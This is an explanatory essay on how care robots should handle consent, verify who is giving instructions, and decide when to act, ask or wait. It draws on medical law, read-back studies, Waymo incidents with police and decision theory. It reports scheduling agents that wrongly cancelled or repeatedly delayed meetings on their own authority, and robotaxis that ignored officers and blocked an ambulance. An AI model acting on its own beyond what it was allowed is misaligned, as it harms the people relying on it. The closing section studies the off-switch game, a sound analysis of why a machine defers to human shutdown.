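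Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) that legal analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany suggest existing law can handle AI, though doctors may have to disclose more while a technology is experimental. They note that "consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the treatment itself, disclosure of the AI's role in it, or a lawful basis for processing the patient's data.

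Data-protection law can require disclosure even when consent law doesn't. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. For health data, the exceptions require explicit consent or a substantial public interest with safeguards. Pruski thinks this right might apply to a robot that operates without meaningful human input, but not to today's surgeon-controlled machines. Newer laws cover more uses of AI. Under the EU's AI Act, patients have had a right since 2 August 2026 to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

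### When a machine replaces the expected surgeon

If a patient agrees to an operation by a particular surgeon and an autonomous robot performs it instead, she may have a claim for battery in the United States, where patients have a right to treatment by the doctor they agreed to. Pruski takes this point from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen and contrasts it with the United Kingdom, where a National Health Service (NHS) patient has no right to a particular surgeon, so the hospital can send a different one. A private patient there who had booked a particular surgeon could sue for breach of contract if that surgeon did not operate.

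Under English law, performing a procedure without the patient's "real" consent may be battery, and failing to explain its risks may be negligence. NHS patients can expect a qualified practitioner, so if a consultant lets a skilled vet do the operation, the vet may have committed battery even if the surgery goes perfectly.

Is the robot more like Dr Jones's scalpel or more like the vet? Pruski thinks there is no battery when the surgeon keeps practical responsibility for the operation. He suggests that more independent machines may be given a legal status that justifies their use without explicit consent, and accepts that hospitals could otherwise face battery claims. Until courts or legislators settle this, a hospital in either country would be wise to write on the consent form which steps the machine will perform and who will supervise it.

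### What surgical patients want to know

In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of the 50, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation in which a robot performs some actions without the surgeon controlling it. But 43% were that willing if the robot controlled the instruments (the abstract gives 46%), and 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

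More people accepted the general idea than accepted a robot controlling the instruments, which is odd because that is much of what such a robot would do. Perhaps some of them imagined something milder when they answered the general question. If a hospital asked only that question, some patients who agreed might change their minds once they heard the details.

The interviews produced four themes:

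- Patients wanted thorough informed consent, so that they could decide what happens to their own bodies.
- They worried about new risks, such as software glitches, power cuts and hacking.
- They trusted the surgeon rather than the machine, and all of them expected the surgeon to be in the room.
- They saw benefits, including greater precision and less tired surgeons.

When participants chose from a list of 18 topics, 98% wanted to know how the robot would be used, 88% the risk of unexpected complications, and 74% how the surgeon would fix a system failure. Only 22% ticked payments from surgeons or hospitals to the robot's manufacturer, so they were making some distinctions, even though people tend to tick most boxes on a list like this. Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose involvement they would also expect to hear about. This counts against treating an autonomous robot as just another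 instrument.

The percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of 50, a result of 56% would be compatible with a true figure from about 42% to 69%, and this sample wasn't random. Fewer than one in ten of the people the team contacted took part, and the interviewer described some benefits of the technology before asking about it. The participants also weren't deciding about a real operation.

### A standing permission for the care robot

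The company could have asked the resident to agree to something like this when she moved in:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | I am on the floor or slumped in a chair, and I don't respond when the robot says my name twice and taps my shoulder. |
| Permitted acts | The robot may call an ambulance and the company's operator, unlock the front door, and look in my handbag for a medical card. If I am breathing normally, it may roll me onto my side. If I am not, it may press on my chest. |
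| Limits | It may not lift me, carry me or give me medicine. It may not press on my chest if my records contain a refusal of resuscitation. It must move away when an ambulance crew or nurse takes over. |
| Who may revoke it | I may cancel any part at any time by telling the robot or a member of staff. If I lack capacity, someone with the legal power to decide about my care may cancel it for me. Nobody else may. |
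| Expiry | It ends after six months, or earlier if I go into hospital, receive a serious diagnosis, or the company changes what the robot can do. |
| In doubt | If the robot can't tell whether I am breathing normally, it should follow the ambulance call handler's instructions. If it can't tell whether this permission is still valid, it should call for help and unlock the door, but ask the operator before relying on this permission to touch me or my bag. |

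The wording about doubt differs between the two actions because mistakes about them do different amounts of harm. An unnecessary ambulance call wastes a crew's time, whereas unnecessary chest compressions can break ribs. Doubt is therefore a reason to be cautious about compressions, but not a reason to put off the call.

With this permission on file, the stranger in the garden doorway could not cancel the resident's consent by saying "Don't touch her". The robot would still have to find out what the stranger meant, because the words might be a warning about a live cable, and her consent does not make the cable safe. If the stranger said that the resident had refused resuscitation, the robot's response to this disputed advance refusal would depend on the law of emergencies.

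The company's software should also store "expired" and "revoked" as different values, because only revoking means the resident has said no. If the permission has expired, nobody knows what she wants now, and the emergency exception may still allow the robot to help her.

A staff member should ask for permission in person and tell the resident how chest compressions or being rolled over could injure her, and how often the robot has got these actions wrong in tests. The robot could help explain this, but Koliou and colleagues conclude that AI cannot establish whether a patient has the capacity to consent or is agreeing voluntarily. They also cite a British experiment in which people read about a consent conversation. When it involved AI, 87.6% judged the consent valid but only 59.5% were satisfied with the exchange. More than 93% were satisfied when the experimenters attributed the same conversation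 to a junior doctor or surgeon.

### Permissions that are too broad or hard to understand

If the resident agrees in a single sentence to "any assistance the robot considers necessary", as a company's lawyers would probably prefer, she can't know what she is agreeing to. A software update could then add new actions without anyone asking her again.

She may also have little choice about signing. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) discusses take-it-or-leave-it contracts, using the example of parents who may feel they have to accept whatever terms come with a social robot because their autistic child might benefit from it. Someone who needs a place in a care home is in a similar position, so the company shouldn't make the room depend on the emergency permission, and it should let her accept the phone call but refuse the chest compressions.

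Even a clear, optional consent form may not be enough. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people respond to lifelike robots with social instincts that persist even when people are informed. A robot can close its eyes while still filming with a camera elsewhere. In one experiment they describe, a robot urged participants to continue with a menial task. Nearly half kept obeying it, although they knew they were free to stop and many thought it was broken or mistaken.

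This is a strong reason to keep the robot from talking people into things. It matters less for a few specific physical actions that the company can demonstrate beforehand. Staff could have the robot roll a volunteer onto his side in front of her and let her practise stopping it. The demonstration would show the company whether she can stop the robot, which her signature wouldn't.

### Turning off a defibrillator near the end of life

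A permission can be specific and well understood when someone gives it and still become outdated. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* reports that most people with an implanted defibrillator die of something other than a sudden heart-rhythm failure, and that doctors can often foresee the last phase of life. If nobody turns the shocks off, the patient can receive them in her final hours. *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU* describes how, in the worst cases, the device may deliver dozens of painful shocks that no longer improve her chance of survival.

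The device is working correctly when it shocks the patient, because it has detected the kind of rhythm it was built to detect. She agreed to the shocks because she wanted to live longer, but now she may only want to be comfortable. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* calls this the paradox of the "automatic lifesaver". Patients, families and clinicians can find it hard to talk about deactivating the device because they associate it with survival.

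Professional guidance treats deactivating an implanted defibrillator as withdrawing a treatment, which is ethically and legally distinct from assisted suicide. A 2010 European consensus statement recommended turning off the shocks before the last moments of life, and timely deactivation has since become more common in Europe. *Patients' Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy*, a German survey, notes that doctors should explain this option before implanting a defibrillator where applicable, but that earlier studies found patients knew little about it.

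*Comprehensive care for people living with heart failure* recommends stopping shocks from an implanted defibrillator in the dying phase once the patient consents. This is kind advice, but the shocks continue by default until somebody raises the subject. It would be safer to ask at set times whether the patient still wants them. One natural time is when surgeons replace the device because its battery is low, but a serious illness can progress much faster than the battery drains, so waiting for a replacement could be too late.

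Patients can keep some of the device's functions and have others turned off. Many defibrillators also work as pacemakers, which stop the heart from beating too slowly. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* recommends turning off the shocks for a patient who wants only comfort care but leaving the pacing on, since she usually can't feel the pacing. Someone also has to be available to make the change. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* cites an American-led consensus statement that requires doctors to settle beforehand how deactivation will work in practice.

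The care company needs the same arrangements. If the resident becomes terminally ill, a nurse should ask her whether she still wants the robot to attempt chest compressions. If she doesn't, the nurse should be able to turn off that one permission the same afternoon and leave the robot able to call for help and unlock the door.

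## Establishing who is giving an instruction and what it means

A standing permission records what a resident has agreed to. The robot also has to deal with live commands from whoever is in the room, and many of these will be unclear. Suppose it is about to help an old man out of bed when a woman in the corridor calls, "Leave him in bed today." The robot has four things to work out:

- Who spoke? It could be the nurse on duty or another resident's visitor.
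- Does she have authority over this act? A nurse can judge whether he is fit to get up. A cleaner who wants to mop the floor first can't.
- What did she mean? Perhaps he should stay in bed all day, or perhaps he should only skip his morning walk.
- Does the instruction still hold? By four o'clock he may feel better, and a different nurse may be in charge.

Each doubt needs its own evidence, and the man's consent remains a separate question.

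### Recognising the speaker

Speaker-recognition software compares a voice with stored samples. It can mistakenly reject the right person or accept the wrong one. Suppose it accepts the nurse's voice as hers 95% of the time and somebody else's voice as hers 2% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the robot hears a command and the software reports a match, how likely is it that the nurse spoke?

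That depends on the prior probability, which is how likely she was to be the speaker before the software analysed the voice. If the prior is p, Bayes' rule gives:

P(nurse spoke, given a match) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

On a weekday morning, she might give half of all the commands in that corridor. Out of 1,000 commands, 500 are hers, and the software accepts 475 of them. It also wrongly accepts 10 of the other 500 as hers. So 475 of the 485 matches, or about 98%, are correct.

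At night she might give only 5% of the commands. The software then accepts, on average, 47.5 of her 50 commands and 19 of the 950 that come from other people. Only 71% of the matches are correct, even though the software is as accurate as it was in the morning.

A robot with access to the staff rota can therefore make much better use of a voice match than one without it. A second check, such as a badge reader, also helps. If the reader had the same error rates as the voice software and their mistakes were unrelated, a match on both would raise the night-time figure from 71% to 99%. People can also forge instructions, and error rates measured on honest speakers won't show how often forgeries succeed.

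The software can only match people whose voices the company has stored. A resident's daughter who visits twice a year is probably not among them, so failing to match the stranger in the garden doorway is only weak evidence that the stranger lacks authority. Hospitals have a similar problem when a doctor they don't know phones in an order. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) passes on advice from the medication-safety organisation ISMP Canada that callers should give their name, licence number and contact details. They should also spell the patient's name and give a second identifier for the patient, such as a date of birth. The robot could ask the stranger for a name and pass it to the remote operator, who has more ways to check it.

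### Checking the speaker's authority

Robotics researchers have mostly treated authority as one part of a larger question, which is when a robot should refuse a command. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a command to do something:

1. Knowledge: it knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Goal priority and timing: it is able to do it right now.
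4. Social role and obligation: its social role obliges it to do it.
5. Normative permissibility: doing it would not violate any normative principle.

The fourth condition covers the speaker's authority. In the software, a supervisor can give the robot any goal except those reserved for an administrator. The central rule is obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ), which means that robot α adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to achieve φ and not permitted to leave φ undone. In the example system, the robot is permitted to leave φ undone only if the act might harm someone, including the robot itself.

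In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a person told a small humanoid robot standing near an edge to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. In another demonstration, the robot refused a command because the speaker didn't have the right role.

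Believing the promise was reasonable when only the robot could get hurt. But if a care robot accepted "I'm a nurse, it's fine" just as easily, anyone who sounded confident could get it to do almost anything. The rules also treat the speaker's rank as a known fact, so a robot that misidentifies the speaker also gets their authority wrong.

In care, authority depends on the act and the patient, so ranking the people who give instructions is not enough. Under the *Prepublication Requirements* (2026) of the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, staff may give drugs ordered by certain practitioners only if those practitioners are acting within state law, including the limits of their profession, and within hospital policy. Similarly, a physiotherapist might be entitled to have the robot help a resident walk but not to change her medicine. The care company needs a record of who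 may order which acts for which residents.

A robot also needs a suitable default for speakers it doesn't know. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) describes a small robot that can learn to refuse one particular person. In the paper's example, the robot tells Rick "I don't take orders from you" but moves when a random user asks it to. That is fine for a toy, but a robot that lifts people should by default refuse a stranger's instruction to do anything that involves touching a resident.

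Some people should also be able to overrule a refusal, because the robot may be wrong. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose these rules:

| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task endangers the user | Yes |
| The task endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
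| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task would make it less efficient, for example by interrupting more important work | In an emergency |

Someone who overrides a machine's refusal must show that they are authorised and accept liability for the result. If the refusal is based on law or ethics, they must also argue their case with the machine.

The rule on unethical and illegal tasks doesn't work when the task involves touching someone. In the earlier example, a nurse orders a hair wash while the resident shakes his head. The wash endangers nobody, so the robot's refusal would rest on law and ethics, and the nurse could override it by accepting liability. But accepting liability doesn't replace the resident's consent. Only he, or someone entitled to decide for him, should be able to override the refusal.

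### Working out what the speaker meant

Hospital staff often have to interpret unclear orders. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied spoken orders given during the treatment of badly injured patients at one American hospital. Their observer stood within five feet of the doctor in charge but could hear only 77.9% of the medication orders. Only 14.1% of the orders included the drug's name, dose and route (such as injection into a vein). None of the 21 orders for blood specified both the product and the blood type. The hospital had reason to look into this because a young woman with O-negative blood had received O-positive after an incomplete order.

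Many of the gaps were probably harmless, because experienced staff take some details for granted. If orders don't have to specify the route, 57.7% of the medication orders were complete. A robot would need the same background knowledge to fill the gaps safely, and would need to recognise when it was guessing.

The standard remedy is read-back, in which the person receiving an order repeats it and the person who gave it confirms or corrects it. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues tested this on 822 calls in which laboratories reported critical results (*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, 2004). Read-back revealed 29 errors, or 3.5%, and took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, which is only about six minutes of talking for each error corrected. In 88 simulated emergencies, read-back also helped anaesthetists take in what colleagues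 told them about a patient (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, 2014).

Repeating an order word for word reveals mishearing but doesn't supply missing details. Ryan and colleagues describe incomplete orders such as "Hang a unit of blood." A nurse could repeat that perfectly without knowing which type to use. A robot should instead say what it is about to do, for example, "I'll keep him in bed until dinner and bring his lunch here. Is that right?" The nurse who gave the order can then correct a wrong assumption that she didn't know the robot had made.

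When reading an order back doesn't resolve the doubt, hospital staff are expected to ask whoever gave the order, but they don't always do so. The Joint Commission (2026) lists cases in which staff departed from medication orders and its surveyors found no evidence that they had contacted the prescriber to clarify them.

American accreditation rules now have less detail on spoken orders. In the 2000s, the Joint Commission set a national goal that staff should write down a spoken order, read it back and get confirmation, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50% in sweeping overhaul* reports that the 2026 manual reduces one standard on verbal orders from ten parts to a two-sentence description. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) lists three requirements for hospitals:

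- They minimise spoken medication orders.
- Only authorised staff accept and record spoken orders.
- Every order carries a date, a time and the authentication of the responsible practitioner.

None of these mentions read-back, but the evidence for it is as good as before, so robot designers should still use it.

It is less clear how much harm ambiguous orders cause. In *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, 37 of 58 errors in giving drugs involved spoken orders, but we can't conclude that speech is riskier without knowing how many orders were spoken overall. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, a much larger audit, covers 11,540 errors, but only 1.3% involved an ambiguous order and 1.2% a misinterpreted one. In 32.3%, staff had misread an order or not read it at all. A robot is unlikely to overlook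 a written order, so ambiguity would probably account for a larger share of its mistakes.

Asking for clarification can mislead people. If someone says "put her in the chair" and one of two chairs is broken, asking "which one?" suggests the robot is willing to use either. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a method for handling commands that may be both ambiguous and morally wrong. Participants in an experiment thought the robot was more intelligent when it used this method, but that isn't evidence that it made fewer mistakes.

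In the kitchen, the robot could ask the stranger, "Is it dangerous to touch her, or has she refused treatment?" If the stranger mentions a live cable, the robot can look for one. If the stranger reports a refusal, the robot needs to know when she made it and whether anyone has a copy.

### Checking that an instruction still holds

The Joint Commission's surveyors also found staff giving medicines in ways that didn't match the most recent orders. A robot can avoid this by storing a time and an end point with each instruction. If the nurse gives no end point, the robot can ask for one during read-back.

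Some instructions lapse when the reason for them disappears. "Don't touch her, the cable's live" no longer applies once somebody has turned off the power. A robot can only work this out if it has stored the reason along with the command.

A newer instruction doesn't always replace an older one. If the nurse says "leave him in bed" at nine and a visitor says "get him up" at ten, the nurse's order still stands. A robot should check who had authority to give each order before it compares when they were given.

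### Combining the four doubts

Suppose the robot puts the chance that it has identified the speaker correctly at 0.98, that she has authority at 0.95, that it has understood her at 0.90, and that the instruction still holds at 0.95. The chance that all four are true is:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

Each probability looks reassuring by itself, but together they leave a one-in-five chance that something is wrong. Whether 0.80 is high enough depends on what the robot would do next.

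Multiplying the four probabilities assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. This is rarely quite true. A noisy corridor, for example, makes both the voice and the words harder to recognise. Dependence makes little difference here, because the chances of error add up to only 0.22, so the combined figure must lie between 0.78 and 0.90, the lowest of the four probabilities. With the night-time voice match of 0.71, the product falls to 0.58 and the possible range widens to 0.51–0.71.

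The calculation also helps the company decide what to improve. Perfect speaker recognition would only raise the total from 0.80 to 0.81. If read-back raised the chance of understanding her from 0.90 to 0.99, the total would be 0.88. In this example, having the robot read the instruction back would help more than buying a better microphone.

### Why stopping needs less proof than starting

Many industrial machines have an emergency stop button that anyone nearby can press without proving who they are. This is sensible because stopping a machine by mistake usually does less harm than starting it by mistake or failing to stop it. If a visitor tells a care robot to stop washing a resident's hair and it obeys, the resident has wet hair for a few minutes. If the visitor tells it to start and it obeys, it may handle someone who never agreed. And if it ignores a genuine "stop" because the voice didn't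 match, it may go on pouring scalding water.

Identity is also hardest to verify when someone urgently needs the robot to stop. A resident shouting in pain may sound very different from the voice samples she recorded when she moved in. Even at the illustrative acceptance rate of 95%, the robot would ignore one in twenty of her stop commands.

The speaker may not need authority to stop the robot either. The resident can withdraw her consent at any time, and a visitor who shouts that a sleeve is caught is giving the robot information it lacks. Sarathy and colleagues argue that a robot needs built-in ways for a change in consent to interrupt even its automatic behaviours, such as how it approaches people. A stop command should likewise interrupt the robot without waiting for the software to identify the speaker.

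Starting again should require the usual proof of authority. Otherwise a visitor could stop the robot and then restart it on a different task.

The wording of a command doesn't always show what kind of command it is. "Stop the pump" halts a motor but also ends a treatment, and in some cases stopping causes harm.

"Don't touch her" sounds like a stop command, and the robot can treat it as one while it calls an ambulance and asks why. But if the stranger means that the resident must not be treated at all, the stranger is refusing medical care on her behalf. Before accepting that refusal, the robot needs proof that she refused treatment herself or that the stranger is entitled to decide for her, and so far it has no proof of either.

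### Robotaxis and traffic officers

Police officers can direct drivers to ignore a sign or a traffic light, so a driverless taxi has to recognise an officer and work out what the officer wants. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had trouble with this in 2025 and 2026.

Police in Los Angeles had their guns drawn on the driver of a pickup truck when a Waymo with passengers inside turned into the junction. ABC Audio (2025) reports that the police hadn't yet blocked off traffic. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress*, the car drove past the truck and slowed almost to a stop while officers yelled at it to keep moving. Slowing down is normally the cautious choice, but here it kept the passengers near the guns for longer. The officers' authority and meaning were both fairly obvious to a human, but the video doesn't show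 which of them the car failed to recognize.

In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, the company and emergency officials confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). An officer eventually got in and drove the car away. The Autopian explains that the car generally has to get permission from a company overseer before someone can drive it. This check makes the car harder to steal, but it can also delay an ambulance.

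On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a Waymo edged towards a gap between the patrol cars until an officer swerved into it. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes. It can be hard to understand because they often use no words or hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He could tell that overtaking was a bad idea without knowing exactly what they meant.

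California banned Waymo from its freeways that month, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. According to Hogan, it also recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic by hand. These incidents attracted attention partly because people filmed them, so they don't show how often robotaxis misunderstand police.

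California had tightened its rules earlier in the year. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The new rules have three main parts that matter here:

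- Companies must respond to calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds.
- Emergency officials can send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.
- Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

The underlying law, the California Legislature's *AB 1777*, requires such a notice to include the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate. A company can lose its permit if its cars violate an area restriction, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

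The first two rules let officials give instructions to the company instead of the car, which makes it easier to check who is giving the instruction and to ask what they mean. Instructing the company works well for keeping cars away from a fire, but less well when an officer has seconds to act. The police in Los Angeles already had a 24-hour hotline to Waymo, but it was little use to officers pointing guns at a suspect. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo about the November incident. Robotaxis will still have to interpret instructions from officers on the road.

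Self-driving cars will also have to respond to bystanders, who usually have no legal power to direct traffic. If a woman waves her arms in front of a flooded road, the car should stop, because she may know about a danger that it can't detect. If she waves it through a red light, it should stay where it is and contact the company that operates it.

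## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Even with good speaker recognition and careful read-back, the robot in the kitchen can only estimate the probability that the resident wants its help. It then has to act, ask somebody or wait. Decision theory, the study of choices under uncertainty, has a simple rule for this, and several of the methods engineers use refine that rule.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the affected person wants the act, or would want it if she could answer. The evidence about speakers, instructions and records feeds into p. The robot can make two mistakes:

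- It doesn't act, although she wanted it to. Call the harm H.
- It acts, although she didn't want it to. Call the wrong W.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. Acting is better when (1 − p)W is less than pH, which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + H)

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to roll the resident onto her side. Let p = 0.6 be the probability that she would want it to, H = 80 the loss from waiting if she would, and W = 20 the loss from acting if she wouldn't. The numbers are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units. The expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 for acting and 0.6 × 80 = 48 for waiting, so the robot should act. It should act whenever p is above 20/(80 + 20) = 0.2, even if she probably wouldn't want it to.

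The robot can also ask. If the answer is always right, the only loss is the delay. A quick question to the stranger might mean a loss of 5, which is less than the expected loss of 8 from acting. A call to the remote operator, who may take minutes to answer, might mean a loss of 15, so the robot would do better to roll her over straight away. In general, asking is the best choice when the loss from the delay is smaller than the expected loss from either acting or waiting.

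The result is sensitive to the numbers:

| Situation | Loss from acting | Loss from waiting | Best choice if asking costs 5 | Best choice if asking costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 48 | Ask | Act |
| She once told staff she'd want this (p = 0.9) | 2 | 72 | Act | Act |
| A note in her handwriting asks robots not to move her (p = 0.1) | 18 | 8 | Ask | Wait |
| She may have hurt her neck (W = 80) | 32 | 48 | Ask | Ask |
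| She is clearly breathing well (H = 10) | 8 | 6 | Ask | Wait |

The robot should calculate a separate threshold for each action. An unwanted ambulance call might have a W of only 1. If H is still 80, the threshold is 1/81, or about 1%, so the robot should call an ambulance almost regardless of what the stranger says.

### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose the stranger gives a wrong answer one time in ten. In the original example, a robot that always did the opposite of what the resident wanted would have an expected loss of 48 + 8 = 56. Wrong answers therefore add 0.1 × 56 = 5.6 to the loss of 5 from delay, so asking has an expected loss of 10.6. Acting is now better, with an expected loss of 8. Asking is better only if fewer than about one answer in nineteen is wrong.

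The robot can often ask the stranger while it drives to the resident and calls an ambulance, so the question causes very little delay.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculated a similar threshold for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The arm can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person is simulated by a script that names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is only 1, and the robot should never ask if that penalty is 10.

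Pathak and Krishna then tested small open vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The models asked about as often when the penalty for asking was high as when it was low. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the start cut how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models' stated confidence was also unrelated to whether they were right. They conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties. Larger models may do better, but a company can measure any model's accuracy before relying on its confidence.

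The wording of a question also affects the error rate. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out that people give more wrong or uncertain answers when a question is hard to answer, which leads to further questions. Their method generates questions about a visible attribute, such as colour, that narrows down the possible objects. In the kitchen, if the robot suspects a cable and has time for only one question, "Is there a live cable?" is better than "Why shouldn't I touch her?"

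### Horvitz's thresholds for acting or opening a dialogue

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied the same reasoning to office software. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that reads incoming email and offers to open the calendar or draft an appointment. It works as follows:

1. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something.
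2. The designer or the user gives a utility, a score for how good an outcome is, to each of four outcomes. The program may act or not act, and the user may or may not want it to.
3. The program calculates the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected utility. This is W/(W + H) again, where H is the utility lost by not providing a wanted service and W is the utility lost by providing an unwanted one.
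4. Two more utilities cover asking, one for when the user wants the service and one for when she doesn't. Asking is usually worse than just doing something she wants, but better than doing something she doesn't want. This replaces the single threshold with two. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

With the kitchen numbers, a reliable answer and a penalty of 5 for asking, the robot should wait if p is below about 0.06, ask if p is between 0.06 and 0.75, and act if p is higher. If the penalty is 15, the robot should ask only if p is between about 0.19 and 0.25. If the penalty is more than 16, it should never ask.

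The thresholds also depend on context. Unwanted help is worse when it interrupts a user who is concentrating, so LookOut needs a higher probability that she wants help before it acts. It needs a lower probability when she is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse.

The method picks the available choice with the highest expected utility if the probabilities and utilities are accurate, but it doesn't limit how often the program makes mistakes. That hardly matters in LookOut, because the user can close an unwanted calendar window. If the user ignores a question, LookOut's animated character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. A care robot can't just drop the question when someone is lying on the floor, so it needs a plan for when nobody answers.

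### Timed transfers of control

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed a way to make such plans. They had built software assistants, each called Friday, for a research group in California. When a Friday detected that its user might be late for a meeting, it could ask her or reschedule the meeting itself.

In an early version, Friday sometimes asked its user for a decision and waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One copy of Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another copy delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

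The team replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, which is a sequence planned in advance. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent decides. (H stands for the human here, not for harm.) A sequence can also include D, an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. Choosing a strategy takes four steps:

1. Estimate how good a decision each party would make.
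2. Estimate how soon each party is likely to answer. Friday's users took about five minutes on average at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device.
3. Estimate how fast the cost of waiting grows, and what it costs to buy time.
4. Calculate the expected utility of the possible sequences and pick the best one.

The agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected benefit of getting the human's decision. Suppose the care robot has called its operator, who takes two minutes to answer on average and is equally likely to answer at any moment. A correct answer saves the robot the expected loss of 8 from acting unasked, so waiting is worth about 8/2 = 4 per minute. If delay causes a loss of 1 per minute at first and the rate doubles every minute, it reaches 4 after two minutes. The robot should give the operator two minutes and then roll the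 resident over. If the loss stayed at 3 per minute, the robot should keep waiting however long the operator took. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the human if the loss per minute doesn't rise and the chance of a response stays constant.

Delaying a decision to give a person more time to respond helps most when she is moderately likely to answer. If she is very likely to answer, the extra time is unnecessary, and if she is very unlikely to, it's wasted. A robot can easily move a bath to the afternoon, but someone in cardiac arrest needs help immediately.

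The chosen strategy has the highest expected utility if the estimates are right. The group's assistants made thousands of these decisions over more than six months, but the decisions were about meetings. A care company would need to know how long its operators take to answer in an emergency. An average measured on quiet afternoons would underestimate the wait on a night when three robots call at once.

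### The off-switch game

Asking people is pointless if the machine ignores the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to defer to them.

The game has one human and one robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The act is worth U to the human, where U can be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

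A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Deferring to her therefore keeps the benefit of good acts and avoids the harm of bad ones. In the kitchen example, rolling the resident over is worth 80 more than waiting if she wants it, and 20 less if she doesn't. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40 on average. Deferring to someone who knows what she wants is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48. The difference is 8, which equals the expected loss from acting and is the most the robot should give up for a reliable answer.

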